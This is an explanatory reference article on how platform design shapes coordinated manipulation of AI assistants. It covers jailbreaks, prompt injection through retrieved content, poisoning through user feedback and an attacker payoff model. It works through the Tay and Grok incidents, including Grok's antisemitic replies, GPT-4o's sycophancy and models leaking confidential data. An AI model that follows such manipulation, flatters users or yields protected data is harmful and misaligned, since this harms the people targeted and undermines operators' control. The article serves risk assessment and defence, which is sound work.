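# How the structure of a deployment platform shapes coordinated manipulation of AI systems

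## Platforms, users and the ways groups manipulate an AI system

A deployment platform is the service through which people use an AI system, including its rules on who can see, join and post, and on how much users must reveal about their identity. The same AI model can run on several platforms at once. It may answer strangers publicly on a social network, reply to one person in a private message, search a company's files for an employee, or return text to other software. The model can face different attackers on each platform, because each gives people a different audience and different ways to work together.

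Coordinated manipulation is an effort by several people, or by one operator with several accounts, to make an AI system act against the intentions of the organisation that runs it. Anyone judging whether a deployment is safe enough needs to examine the platform as well as the model, because a tester asking questions in a private chat learns little about what a thousand people could do together in a public thread.

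### Basic terms

Today's AI assistants run on large language models, programs that produce text one piece at a time. The developer of a product normally begins every conversation with a system prompt, which tells the model in ordinary language what its job is and what it should refuse. The user's message follows, along with any documents the product has fetched. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the weaknesses of such products to this arrangement in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, so text meant only as data can work as a command.

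A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards should prevent. In prompt injection, the AI reads content containing hidden instructions, such as a web page or an email, and follows them as if its user had given them. NIST calls this the "indirect" form and also recognises a "direct" form, in which users type the overriding instructions themselves. The difference between jailbreaks and hidden instructions matters for defence because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas hidden instructions come from a third party and often harm the user.

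Red teaming tests a system by having people or programs attack it on purpose. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find. A large group will often have more of all three than the test team.

### Four settings

On an open broadcast platform, the AI's answers are public by default. The main example is the social network X, where anyone can tag Grok, xAI's assistant, and get a reply in the same thread. On a closed messaging network, the AI answers in private or group conversations that outsiders cannot see, as Meta AI does inside WhatsApp. An enterprise tool is an AI system that has access to an organisation's data and is used by people inside the organisation with known accounts. API access means that software uses a model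 through a programming interface, usually with a paid account and a key (a secret code that identifies the customer).

These settings differ in who sees an output, how well the service can identify its users, how easily an output spreads, and how easily users can act together. The table shows what is typical of each setting, though a particular product may differ.

| Setting | Who sees an output | How well the service identifies users | How easily an output spreads | How easily users act together |
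|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open broadcast platform | Anyone, by default | Poorly; people can open several accounts under invented names | Very easily; it is already public | Very easily; strangers can watch, copy and join in |
| Closed messaging network | One person, or the members of a group | Partly; an account has a phone number or similar, but the service sees little of what people say | By forwarding or screenshot | Easily inside a group, and out of the operator's sight |
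| Enterprise tool | An employee, sometimes a team | Well; the employer issues the accounts | Little outside the organisation, though it can travel in documents and emails | With more risk; each user has a name and a job to lose |
| API access | The customer's software, then whomever it serves | The paying customer fairly well, the people behind that customer hardly at all | As far as the customer's product carries it | Easily for one operator, who can automate requests across several keys |

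An AI output can be public and still reach few people. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 public exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. An attacker on a broadcast platform is hoping for the rare answer that reaches far more people, and the median does not show how often that happens.

The kind of identification that matters against groups is account linkage, the service's ability to tell that different accounts belong to the same actor. An operator can have some information to use for this even if it cannot read what users write. WhatsApp, for example, cannot read personal messages, because end-to-end encryption lets only the people in the chat read them, and it keeps no general log of who writes to whom. But it can see which phone numbers belong to which group, and once it has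 found a case of abuse, it can look at who is messaging whom.

Real products mix these settings, and WhatsApp alone offers several audiences for the same assistant. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* reports that when a member mentions Meta AI in a chat, everyone there sees the question and the answer. In the side panel being tested, only one person sees them. Meta has also announced an incognito mode for conversations that even the company cannot read, according to Engadget's *WhatsApp users can soon have private conversations with Meta AI*. WhatsApp does not count messages to businesses as end-to-end encrypted, because many firms store them with Meta.

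Users also mix settings, for example by posting a screenshot of a strange answer from a private chat on a social network. The output then has a public audience, although the operator's logs still show a conversation with a single reader. Similarly, a company may buy API access to run a public bot, which the model's provider sees only as one paying customer even though the bot works as a broadcast platform. Rating each feature of a product on the four properties is therefore safer than assigning the whole product to one setting.

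### Four routes of influence

Users can influence a deployed model by asking it directly, writing in a conversation it reads, planting content it later retrieves, and supplying feedback or other material for its training.

Users can make direct requests of the AI system in all four settings, but the settings differ in what else they allow. On a broadcast platform, the request and the answer are public posts. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study of sexualised images made without consent, points out that an abuser once had to find a tool, supply a picture, generate the image in private and then distribute it elsewhere, whereas a single post on X does all of this. API customers can often adjust how random the model's output is or see the probabilities it assigned to its words. NIST notes that restricting such options makes some attacks less effective.

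Shared context is text by several people that the AI reads before answering, such as a thread or a group chat. *GroupGPT* (2026), a design for a group-chat assistant, defines the context for message i as all messages up to and including it, Cᵢ = {u₁, …, uᵢ}, though in practice the system may use only the most recent N messages. Anyone who can post inside that window can change what the model reads before it answers somebody else. This is the usual situation on X, where Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of requests to Grok were replies inside existing threads.

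Models have trouble telling apart the people in a group conversation. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in simulated workplaces. The interfaces put everyone's messages under a single "user" role, with names attached. When the simulated colleagues gave conflicting orders, nearly all the models followed instructions less accurately. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, while that of GLM-5.3, the best model overall, fell from 94.2% to 91.2%. In another test, the models had to protect confidential data from some users who falsely claimed permission to see it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score dropped from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Because the workplaces and staff were simulated, the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

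A platform's design determines how much of a group's text reaches the model, and so how much opportunity members have to manipulate it together. In ChatGPT's group chats, a pilot that began winding down in July 2026 according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, the model followed the whole conversation and decided when to speak. In WhatsApp groups, Meta can access only messages that mention Meta AI or that members deliberately share with it, according to Factly, which cites WhatsApp's help pages. Enterprise tools create this opportunity when a team shares one assistant, and an API does so only if the customer's product feeds in text from several people.

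An attacker may be able to influence an AI's answer without taking part in the conversation, by writing a document, web page or email that the AI retrieves. Prompt injection usually works this way. The risk matters most in enterprise tools, which read mail and files that outsiders may have sent, and in API products that developers have connected to outside sources. Broadcast platforms are also exposed. X says that Grok can search public posts and the web in real time, so a post can reach the model even if nobody has replied to it. Messaging assistants are exposed too if they can search the web or open links.

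Manipulation through feedback and later training works more slowly, and can change the model for everyone. Company policy largely determines whether this route is open. X may pass public posts and conversations with Grok to xAI for training. Users can opt out, but X may still use conversations that they rate with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* sets out a similar rule for individual ChatGPT users, but by default the company does not train on data from its business products or API. Groups can therefore use this route mainly in consumer products, unless a business or API customer opts in.

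User votes can change how a commercial model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which nobody had coordinated. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that this feedback likely amplified the shift. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

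Whether a group could steer a model on purpose this way is less certain. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes training small open models on simulated feedback in which an attacker controlled only prompts and votes. With 200 malicious examples among 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice trials, up from 5%. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. In a test with fake financial news, 100 of them among 10,000 honest ones still produced the false answer 73% of the time, against 34% without any attack. This suggests that a large body of honest users doesn't reliably dilute a few bad ones. But on open questions about the animal or the news, the model mostly fell back on what it had learned before, and even 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000 produced the false content in only 16% of answers.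 The attack worked better with insecure programming code, which appeared in 60% of open-ended answers with the smaller dose. Commercial systems may also filter feedback in ways these experiments could not examine. In an older case, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, but Tay updated itself in real time.

### Four forms of group action

People use "coordinated" to mean at least four different things, and a defence against one may not work against another. The examples below are invented.

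An organised attack is coordinated manipulation that a group plans in advance. For example, forty members of a forum might agree to simultaneously post the same false story in one thread and then ask the assistant whether it is true. Each member is a real person using their own account, so account linkage finds nothing wrong, and the defence has to focus on the conversation instead. An operator can watch for sudden bursts of similar posts and stop the assistant from treating agreement within a thread as evidence.

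People can copy a manipulation without coordinating. For example, a screenshot of an assistant insulting a mayor becomes popular, and by evening thousands of people have typed the same request to see whether it works for them. Most are curious and will have moved on by the next day, so banning them is slow, unfair and largely useless. It helps to fix that one weakness quickly, before many people copy the request, and to keep the successful output from spreading further.

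Pooled methods are attack techniques that a community develops, rates and shares. Members of a chat server might keep a ranked list of jailbreaks for writing scam emails, and each member then uses it alone from a private account. To the service's operators, they look like unrelated individuals asking for different things at different times. Patching one prompt achieves little because the list holds many more, so defenders need to follow the community's work and test against whole families of techniques. The list may also remain useful after the original product is gone. NIST notes that some attacks work across many requests and carry over from one model to another, so an enterprise tool can have a weakness that hobbyists found in a different product.

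In a many-account operation, one actor works through numerous accounts that appear unrelated. For example, a firm might open three hundred accounts and ask a few questions from each, so that it can copy a model's answers without reaching any account's limit. The right defense is to link related accounts and make new ones harder to open. Fontana and colleagues used several accounts for a harmless purpose, collecting about 60,000 public Grok conversations a day through ten accounts because sending every request from one would have made a block or a rate limit more likely. They also capped their total number of requests, which an attacker would not do.

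Three of the forms can look alike to an operator at first because each may appear as a spike of similar requests. The timing and the accounts help to tell them apart. Imitation usually follows a visible post and spreads from it. An organised attack is more likely to start all at once with no public trigger, and a many-account operation tends to leave shared traces such as payment details or devices. Pooled methods may produce no spike at all. One form can also lead to another. A planned attack can use a technique from a shared list, and if that attack succeeds in public, strangers will copy it.

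## Working out who would attack and what they would gain

An assessor can identify likely attackers by asking, for each feature of the platform, who would gain if the AI misbehaved there. Suppose a railway company has an AI assistant that answers passengers on its public social media account. The assistant will attract people who want an audience, who might be passengers angry about a cancelled train, jokers, or campaigners who want the railway nationalised. A fraudster might want the official account to post a link to a fake refund page. If the assistant answers in private messages instead, most of that audience is gone, and the people with a reason to attack want something for themselves, such as another passenger's booking details.

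Inside the company, the assistant can read contracts and staff files, which might interest a curious employee or one about to join a competitor. If the company also sells access through an API, possible attackers also include customers who break its terms of use and rivals who want to copy the model's answers. The assessor should add anyone who can give the AI text without an account, such as a supplier whose invoices it reads.

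A list like this soon becomes too long to act on. Estimating what each attacker stands to gain, even roughly, helps to rank it.

### A simple payoff model

The following formula is this reference's own illustration, not an established result, and most of the numbers used with it are invented. An attacker's expected gain is

G = P(V + wR) − nc − DL

P is the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then P = 1 − (1 − p)^n. V is what the output is worth to the attacker even if nobody else sees it. R is the number of people who see the output, and w is what each viewer is worth to the attacker. c is the money or time each attempt takes. D is the chance that someone sanctions the attacker, and L is what the attacker then loses.

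A prankster on an open broadcast platform might make 50 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. The prankster has no private use for the output (V = 0) and no fear of punishment (D = 0). Each attempt costs 0.02 and each viewer is worth 0.01, in units such as dollars. The probability that all 50 attempts fail is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so the probability of at least one success, P, is about 0.395. One patient person therefore has a fair chance of exploiting a weakness that a short test would probably miss.

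The 50 attempts cost 1 in total. If the successful answer gets 44 viewers, the median that Bobek and colleagues measured for Grok's replies, the expected reward is only about 0.17. With 100,000 viewers it is about 395. Now suppose that a share q of successes reaches 100,000 people and the rest reach 44. The attack breaks even when

0.395 × [1,000q + 0.44(1 − q)] = 1

which gives a q of about 0.0021, or one success in 480. Almost all of the incentive comes from the rare answer that goes viral.

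The break-even point is sensitive to how long the prankster spends trying and how much that time is worth. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, most of whom estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. If 15 minutes of the prankster's time is worth 5 rather than 1, about one success in 82 has to go viral. If it is worth 1 but the prankster stops at the first success, the average number of attempts falls from 50 to about 40, and one viral success in 640 is enough.

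Working as a group can make an attack worthwhile even if the result never goes viral. Suppose a community's shared method raises the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 20%. Five attempts then have a 0.67 probability of at least one success, at a total cost of 0.1. Even with an audience of only 44, the expected gain is about 0.30, which exceeds the cost. Limiting how far the AI's answers spread might discourage a lone prankster, but it would do much less to discourage someone with a good shared method. A group can also divide the work. If 50 people each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.395, the same as if one person made all 50 attempts, but the cost to each person is only 0.02.

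### The other three settings

Changing V, D and R adapts the formula to the other settings. In the API example, the number, cost and success rate of the attempts also change.

| Invented attacker | P | V | wR | nc | DL | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster on a broadcast platform, 44 viewers | 0.395 | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 0 | −0.83 |
| The same prankster, 100,000 viewers | 0.395 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 394 |
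| Fraudster who wants a scam script from a messaging assistant | 0.395 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Employee who wants a confidential file from an enterprise tool | 0.395 | 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 19,750 | −17,776 |
| Outsider who wants the same file and plants instructions in emails | 0.395 | 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,974 |
| API customer who automates 5,000 attempts | 0.993 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 84 |

The fraudster on the messaging network doesn't need an audience, because the script itself is useful. In this row, the fraudster is assumed to have a 1% chance of losing an account that costs 10 to replace. Under the row's assumptions, the attack is worthwhile if the script is worth more than about 2.8. Making the assistant's answers harder to forward would not change that threshold.

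The employee's row is based on a loss of 50,000 if the employee is fired, and on each attempt being as likely to be noticed as to succeed, so D is also 0.395. The attack then makes sense only if the file is worth more than the job. Repeated attempts don't help the employee, because they raise the risk along with the chance of success. The outsider wants the same file but has no job there to lose, so the expected gain is positive. An assessor who finds that staff have strong reasons to behave should therefore look next at who can send them documents.

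The API customer succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, but automation allows so many attempts that success is almost certain. The expected gain in this row reflects an even chance of losing an account worth 20. If the customer has ten such accounts and the provider can link them and close them all together, the loss rises to 200 and the expected gain falls to about −6, which is one reason to monitor across accounts.

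### Why people attack AI systems

Research on motives suggests that many people would attack a model even when the formula gives them no reason to. Inie and colleagues conducted interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, starting with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks. Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described getting stuck for an hour or two on something they had not really meant to try.

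Such people have a negative c because they enjoy the attempts themselves. They may keep going even without an audience or a use for the result. Limiting reach or slowing attacks will not reliably deter them, and a harder puzzle may attract them more.

Other interviewees had motives closer to the terms in the formula. Some tested models for a living, and one hoped the hobby would lead to a job. Many mentioned social credit. One recalled that about 100,000 people saw a tweet in which ChatGPT had rewritten a pop song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. That post was harmless, but an output that breaks the rules could reach a similar audience. Several worried about the technology and wanted to show that its safeguards fail against a clever opponent.

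These interviews can't show how common criminal motives are. Inie and colleagues studied people who shared their methods openly, and they defined the activity as non-malicious. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal.

A survey of ordinary users gives a better idea of how common the milder motives are. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least once a week for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. Of the 351 who said a chatbot had refused them something, 231 had tried to get the output anyway, including one who was writing a book with a gory scene. Of those 231, 129 were exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Some gave more than one reason.

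None of these reasons requires an audience, so an assessor should expect some jailbreak attempts even in private settings. But the survey may have missed people who wanted something to post, since showing off wasn't one of the reasons respondents could choose. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often be a better description than jailbreaking. They add that curiosity can still do damage at work, where a chatbot may have access to customer or payroll data.

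Openly hostile requests seem to be a small share of the total. Bobek and colleagues classed 0.4% of the requests to Grok in their sample as harassment. On a large service that is still a lot of requests, since 0.4% of a million is 4,000.

Public attacks attract defenders as well as imitators. Many of the researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) took up red teaming after seeing users get around a model's safeguards and share the conversations online.

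### Why some attackers want publicity and others avoid it

A prankster or a campaigner wants an audience. One person whom Inie and colleagues interviewed wasn't concerned about a private chatbot being rude when only the user sees it ("who cares, right?"), but saw a problem when people can make a bot insult others in public.

A thief has the opposite interest because every viewer is a possible witness. This makes w negative, and a larger R also raises D. A thief who is discovered may lose the method as well as the account. Developers keep updating their models, and Inie and colleagues found that a prompt that works one day may fail the next. Suppose a hidden method earns its owner 100 a week and would otherwise last a year. If someone notices it after the first week and the developer fixes the weakness, the owner loses about 5,100 in future earnings, which counts toward L.

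This difference affects what an operator can learn from past incidents. Because attackers who want publicity reveal their own attacks, a shortage of public incidents is somewhat reassuring for a broadcast platform. The operator of an enterprise tool can infer very little from that, because thieves try to leave no evidence. An operator may also be able to win over some of the people who enjoy finding weaknesses by paying or crediting them for private reports, a reward that doesn't depend on an audience. The reward would have to compete with what a viral post is worth to them, and it wouldn't appeal to a campaigner who wants to embarrass the company.

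### Anonymity and real-name rules

An operator might hope to deter attackers by checking users' identities, which should raise both D and L. Most of the evidence comes from studies of abusive comments, so it applies to attacks on AI only by analogy.

South Korea provides the best-known test. From July 2007, a law required its largest websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. Users could still appear under a pseudonym, but the site could trace it to a real person. Online libel carried a sentence of up to three years in prison. In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim compared posts on two forums before and after the law. On a political forum where people used pseudonyms, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after. Over the same period a year earlier, it had risen from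 5.95% to 6.68%. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share hardly changed.

We would expect that pattern if traceability restrains people. But Cho and Kim also followed individuals who had sworn in the month before the law. Those who had posted only once swore less afterwards, while the most frequent posters swore more. The law may have worked best on people who would have caused little trouble anyway. The Korean Communications Commission found a much smaller effect overall, concluding that the law had reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012), which cites a TechCrunch report.

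Later evidence from the same country points the other way. In *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, Cho and Kwon (2015) analysed 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the election campaign of April 2012. The authorities had already announced that the law would end, and only five of the sites still checked identities. On those five, 18.1% of comments contained abusive language, compared with 11.5% on the others.

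The checks may have changed who commented. People who wrote at least ten comments produced 48% of all comments on the sites with checks and 21% elsewhere. Cho and Kwon suggest that the extra effort put off casual commenters, leaving the most opinionated. When they compared commenters who wrote similar amounts, they still found more abuse on the sites with checks, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

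Cho and Kwon also distinguish being known to the authorities from being visible to other readers. Commenters could log in with a social media account, which showed their profile beside their comments. Among those who did, 10.7% of comments were abusive, compared with 17.0% among people who logged in another way. Again, people chose how to log in, so the visible profile may not have caused the whole difference.

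Visibility doesn't restrain everyone. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, examined 532,197 comments on a German petition website that asked all commenters for their real names and addresses but let them hide their names from the public. Those who showed their names were slightly more aggressive than those who hid them, and the gap widened when the petition concerned a controversy or scandal. Rost and colleagues argue that people who believe they are punishing wrongdoing want to be seen, because a name makes their criticism more credible and brings them recognition. The audience may explain the contrast with the Korean news sites, since people who comment on a petition can expect most readers to agree with them, while a news site is more likely to have readers from both sides.

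Requiring real names in an AI deployment could therefore deter a joker with a reputation to protect without stopping a campaigner. It might even help the campaigner, who can treat an attack under a real name as an act of protest.

*From toxicity to conformity*, a study of communities on the messaging service Telegram, treats anonymity as something that strengthens a group's existing norms, good or bad, rather than as a cause of abuse in itself. If that also holds for attacks on AI, anonymity is most dangerous in communities that admire such attacks. Removing anonymity may not change people who are set on causing trouble. In *Why Do People Sometimes Wear an Anonymous Mask?*, a week-long study of online behaviour, people who wanted anonymity in order to be toxic also reported more bad behaviour under their own names.

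An operator can make users more accountable without naming them. In March 2020 Naver, South Korea's leading web portal, began showing each commenter's past comments but not their identity. Kim, Han and Jiang (2023), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, found that malicious comments fell, but so did comments of every other kind. Naver's own figures, reported by Bu in *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%*, show that the number of comments deleted for breaking the rules was 63.3% lower in June than at the start of the year, while the total number of comments fell by only 0.7%. By then Naver had also let users block one another and improved its automatic filter, so its figures don't isolate the effect of showing comment histories.

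Some of the abuse may have moved elsewhere. Jin-gyu Lee reported in *Portal's 'Clean Declaration'... Have Malicious Commenters Really Disappeared?* that abusive commenters seemed to be moving to Instagram and YouTube as the Korean portals tightened their rules. Attackers can also switch products when several offer the same AI model. If the messaging version requires a phone number and a public version doesn't, they can develop a technique on the public version and use the phone number only once they know the technique works.

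Identity checks also burden honest users. In August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the 2007 law requiring real names online. The judges found that it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment (Youkyung Lee, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, 2012). The stored identities also attracted hackers, according to Poynter. The court has since upheld identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, but only by five votes to four (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System on Public Institution*).

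The value chosen for D should reflect how often the operator notices attackers and acts against them. An identity check that leads to no action adds almost nothing to D.

### Limits of the model

The least reliable number in the formula is w, because platforms can count viewers but nobody can directly measure what a viewer is worth to an attacker. The value is also unlikely to rise in proportion to the audience, since one journalist may matter more than ten thousand strangers. Someone trying to discredit a politician the week before an election may spend almost any amount of money or effort. People who attack for status may care more about impressing a few friends they respect than about a post going viral.

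The formula for P assumes that attempts are independent. Fifty versions of the same bad idea may all fail, which would leave the real chance of success far below 0.395. A group whose members think differently is likely to come closer to that figure than one person. The formula also assumes that one success is enough, but an attacker who is copying a model gains a little from every answer.

For these reasons the model is better at ranking attackers than at predicting how many there will be. A sensible precaution is to change each uncertain number by a factor of ten and see whether the ranking changes. The prankster's result depends heavily on how much each viewer is worth. If the value is 0.001 instead of 0.01, about one success in 40 has to go viral for the attack to be worthwhile. If it is 0.1, the median audience of 44 is enough.

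## Assessing an AI that answers in public

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known early case of users turning a public AI against the company that ran it. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter, now X, on 23 March 2016. Anyone could tweet at it, and it answered in public in the style of a teenager. Users soon baited it into racist and antisemitic posts, including praise for Hitler (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

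In a public apology two days after Tay's launch, the Microsoft research executive Peter Lee wrote that the company had built filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the bot to make talking to it a positive experience. Studies like these can show how individuals get on with a bot, but they are much less likely to show what happens when thousands of strangers can watch one another's attempts and copy the ones that work.

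Much of what the users did took no skill. In many of the reported cases, they told Tay to repeat a sentence and it did, though it also produced offensive replies without that command. It is unclear how much of the damage came from Tay learning from its users, which is the usual explanation, because repeating a sentence requires no learning.

Tay tweeted more than 96,000 times in the roughly 16 hours before Microsoft took it offline, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That is about 100 tweets a minute. If a moderator needed ten seconds to read a tweet, checking every one before it appeared would have required about 17 people working without a break.

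Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Fortune (2016) noted that he did not explain the oversight. He also did not say how many accounts took part, when the attack started or whether the participants had agreed on anything beforehand. Press reports at the time traced some of the activity to the message board 4chan, where users encouraged one another.

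The label "coordinated attack" in an incident report could describe an organised campaign, people sharing methods, or people imitating what they saw. A company whose product has just praised Hitler has an obvious reason to prefer the word "attack". Checking whether the abusive requests began before or after the first popular screenshot can help distinguish between these explanations. If Tay had refused to repeat users' sentences, the easiest method of manipulating it would probably have failed, whoever was behind it.

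### The comparison with XiaoIce

Lee contrasted Tay with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had run in China since 2014 and that had about 40 million users. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts that some journalists called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" of the two. The platform may explain the difference. People typically messaged XiaoIce from their phones, often about a broken heart or a lost job, and a user who got it to write something vile in a private chat would have had no audience.

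But too much else differed for the comparison to support that conclusion. The bots used different languages in different countries, and China restricts what people may write online far more than the United States does. Microsoft had had two years to find and fix XiaoIce's faults, but less than a day to do the same for Tay. XiaoIce's users wanted company, while many of Tay's were trying a novelty the press had just reported. XiaoIce was also on Weibo, a public network much like Twitter, so the comparison was not strictly between a private bot and a public one.

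Failures in private chats are also harder to count. Any journalist could see a shocking reply on Twitter, whereas the same reply in a private chat reached one person, who might never have mentioned it. XiaoIce may have failed less often, or outsiders may have heard about fewer of its failures. A fair test would give similar users the same version of a bot, with the same instructions, in public and in private.

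### Grok's failure in July 2025

Nine years after Tay, Grok failed on the same network, and this time the operator published a partial explanation. On 4 July 2025 Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, announced that Grok had improved significantly. Within four days it was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character.

xAI gave its explanation in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update brought some old instructions back into use for Grok's public account. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran experiments that included ablations, which means taking parts out and seeing what changes. It identified three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context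 and language and reflect them in its response. The third asked it to reply "just like a human" and to keep the reply engaging.

A hypothetical thread shows how these instructions could make one answer affect the next. Someone complains about a news story, and three people respond with slurs. A fifth person tags Grok and asks what it thinks. The model receives the thread along with its instructions, and matching the thread's tone now means writing something close to a slur. Its reply appears under the others and becomes part of what the model reads when a sixth person, who may be polite, asks a question. xAI confirmed the main steps, saying that Grok prioritized earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly and reinforced leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech.

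Testing a bot with single questions in a fresh chat will miss this fault because there is no thread for the bot to match. Testing the private Grok app might not have helped either, since xAI traced the problem to software behind the public account. xAI ran its ablations after the scandal, but it could have run them before the update went live.

The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI's staff had noticed the bad replies that morning, so the update stayed live for at least three hours after they noticed. In the sample that Bobek and colleagues collected earlier that year, Grok's median response time was 2.68 minutes. At that pace, a user who waited for each answer before asking the next question could get about 67 answers in three hours.

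### Did users manipulate Grok?

Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which opened it up to manipulation. xAI likewise said in its statement that Grok had picked up extremist views from users' posts. The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had written some of the antisemitic posts without such prompting.

News reports from that week support Johnston. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. In NPR's account, the most notorious thread began with the bot's own output. Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot as an X user named Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods, and added an antisemitic catchphrase about her surname. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews. Far-right figures then noticed, including Andrew Torba, the founder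 of the social network Gab. Under Torba's post, someone asked Grok which historical figure would be best suited to "deal with this problem", and it named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts elsewhere goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

The dates also pose a problem for xAI's explanation. On the Sunday, the day before the update, Grok had already blamed "Jewish executives" for "forced diversity", according to The Forward's *Calling itself ‘MechaHitler,’ Elon Musk’s AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies*. The revived instructions cannot explain that post, but a separate change might. NPR reports that xAI had also altered Grok's system prompt that weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on the Tuesday.

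The most plausible explanation is that xAI's instructions made the bot offensive, and people who enjoyed the result pushed it further. Some certainly manipulated it, but mostly after the first offensive replies had attracted them. This was the second such failure in about two months. In May 2025 Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. An assessor who had approved Grok in April would not have seen either set of instructions.

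xAI then published Grok's new system prompt. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes it, the new version told Grok to avoid engaging directly with users who seemed to be trying to manipulate or provoke it. It still encouraged politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them. Spotting provocateurs is sensible, but it would have done nothing about replies that nobody had provoked.

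### The image-editing wave

The next failure was much larger. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, as The Independent reports. A user could reply to someone's picture and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

The New York Times analysis *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. Many of the requests were to undress women and children in photographs.

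This looks largely like imitation. The surge followed a visible example from an account with a very large audience, each public request showed the next person what to type, and none of the reports describes a shared plan. The new feature surely also contributed, but it came out only two days before Musk's post, so the totals can't separate the two effects.

It is debatable whether most of these users were manipulating Grok. It did what they asked without being tricked, and its owner had just publicised the same kind of edit, though of himself. Others did work around safeguards. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents that identified substitute words people used to get past Grok's filters.

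X restricted the feature in steps. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), it limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. X also blocked newly generated images of that kind where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. None of this applied to Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual images in private.

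The public setting also limited what X could achieve by deleting posts. A single post on X both makes and publishes an image, so the image is public before a moderator or the person in it can object. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of Grok's output, and 29 of them were still on X on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that pictures remained available at their direct web addresses even after the posts disappeared. Such a service therefore needs to run its checks before publication.

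### Why the estimates range from 3% to 65%

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. Scaled up to the full set, that comes to 3,002,712 images, according to the results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

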